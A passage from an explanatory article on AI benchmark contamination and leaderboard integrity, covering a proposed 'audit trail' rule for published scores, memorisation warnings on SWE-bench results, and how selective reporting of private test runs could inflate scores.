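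Unequal practice distorts rankings in the same way. In their paper on training on the test task, Hardt and his co-authors proposed fine-tuning every model on the same practice questions before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it requires models that outsiders can train and can't remove answers a model has already memorised.

Ganhotra proposes a more modest rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to disclose how the benchmark was checked, which tasks were removed and what the hidden tests required beyond the instructions. They would have to describe the steps taken against leaks and the remaining uncertainty, and give a separate score for any questions that were cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check.

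OpenAI published the overall findings of its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro but, according to Ganhotra, not its verdict on each task, so other developers can't recalculate their scores without the broken tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it put an asterisk beside the model's SWE-bench Pro score to note evidence of memorisation. Anthropic put a similar warning in a footnote for Claude Opus 4.7, but both companies still reported the full score.

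An audit trail would make careless errors easier to find, as the published training data did with Soofi S. It would help less against a company that wanted to cheat, because outsiders would still depend on the company's account of its training data, and the available detection methods are too unreliable to check that account. The trail would also need to list private test runs, because otherwise a company could publish a complete audit of the benchmark and still report only the best of 27 scores.
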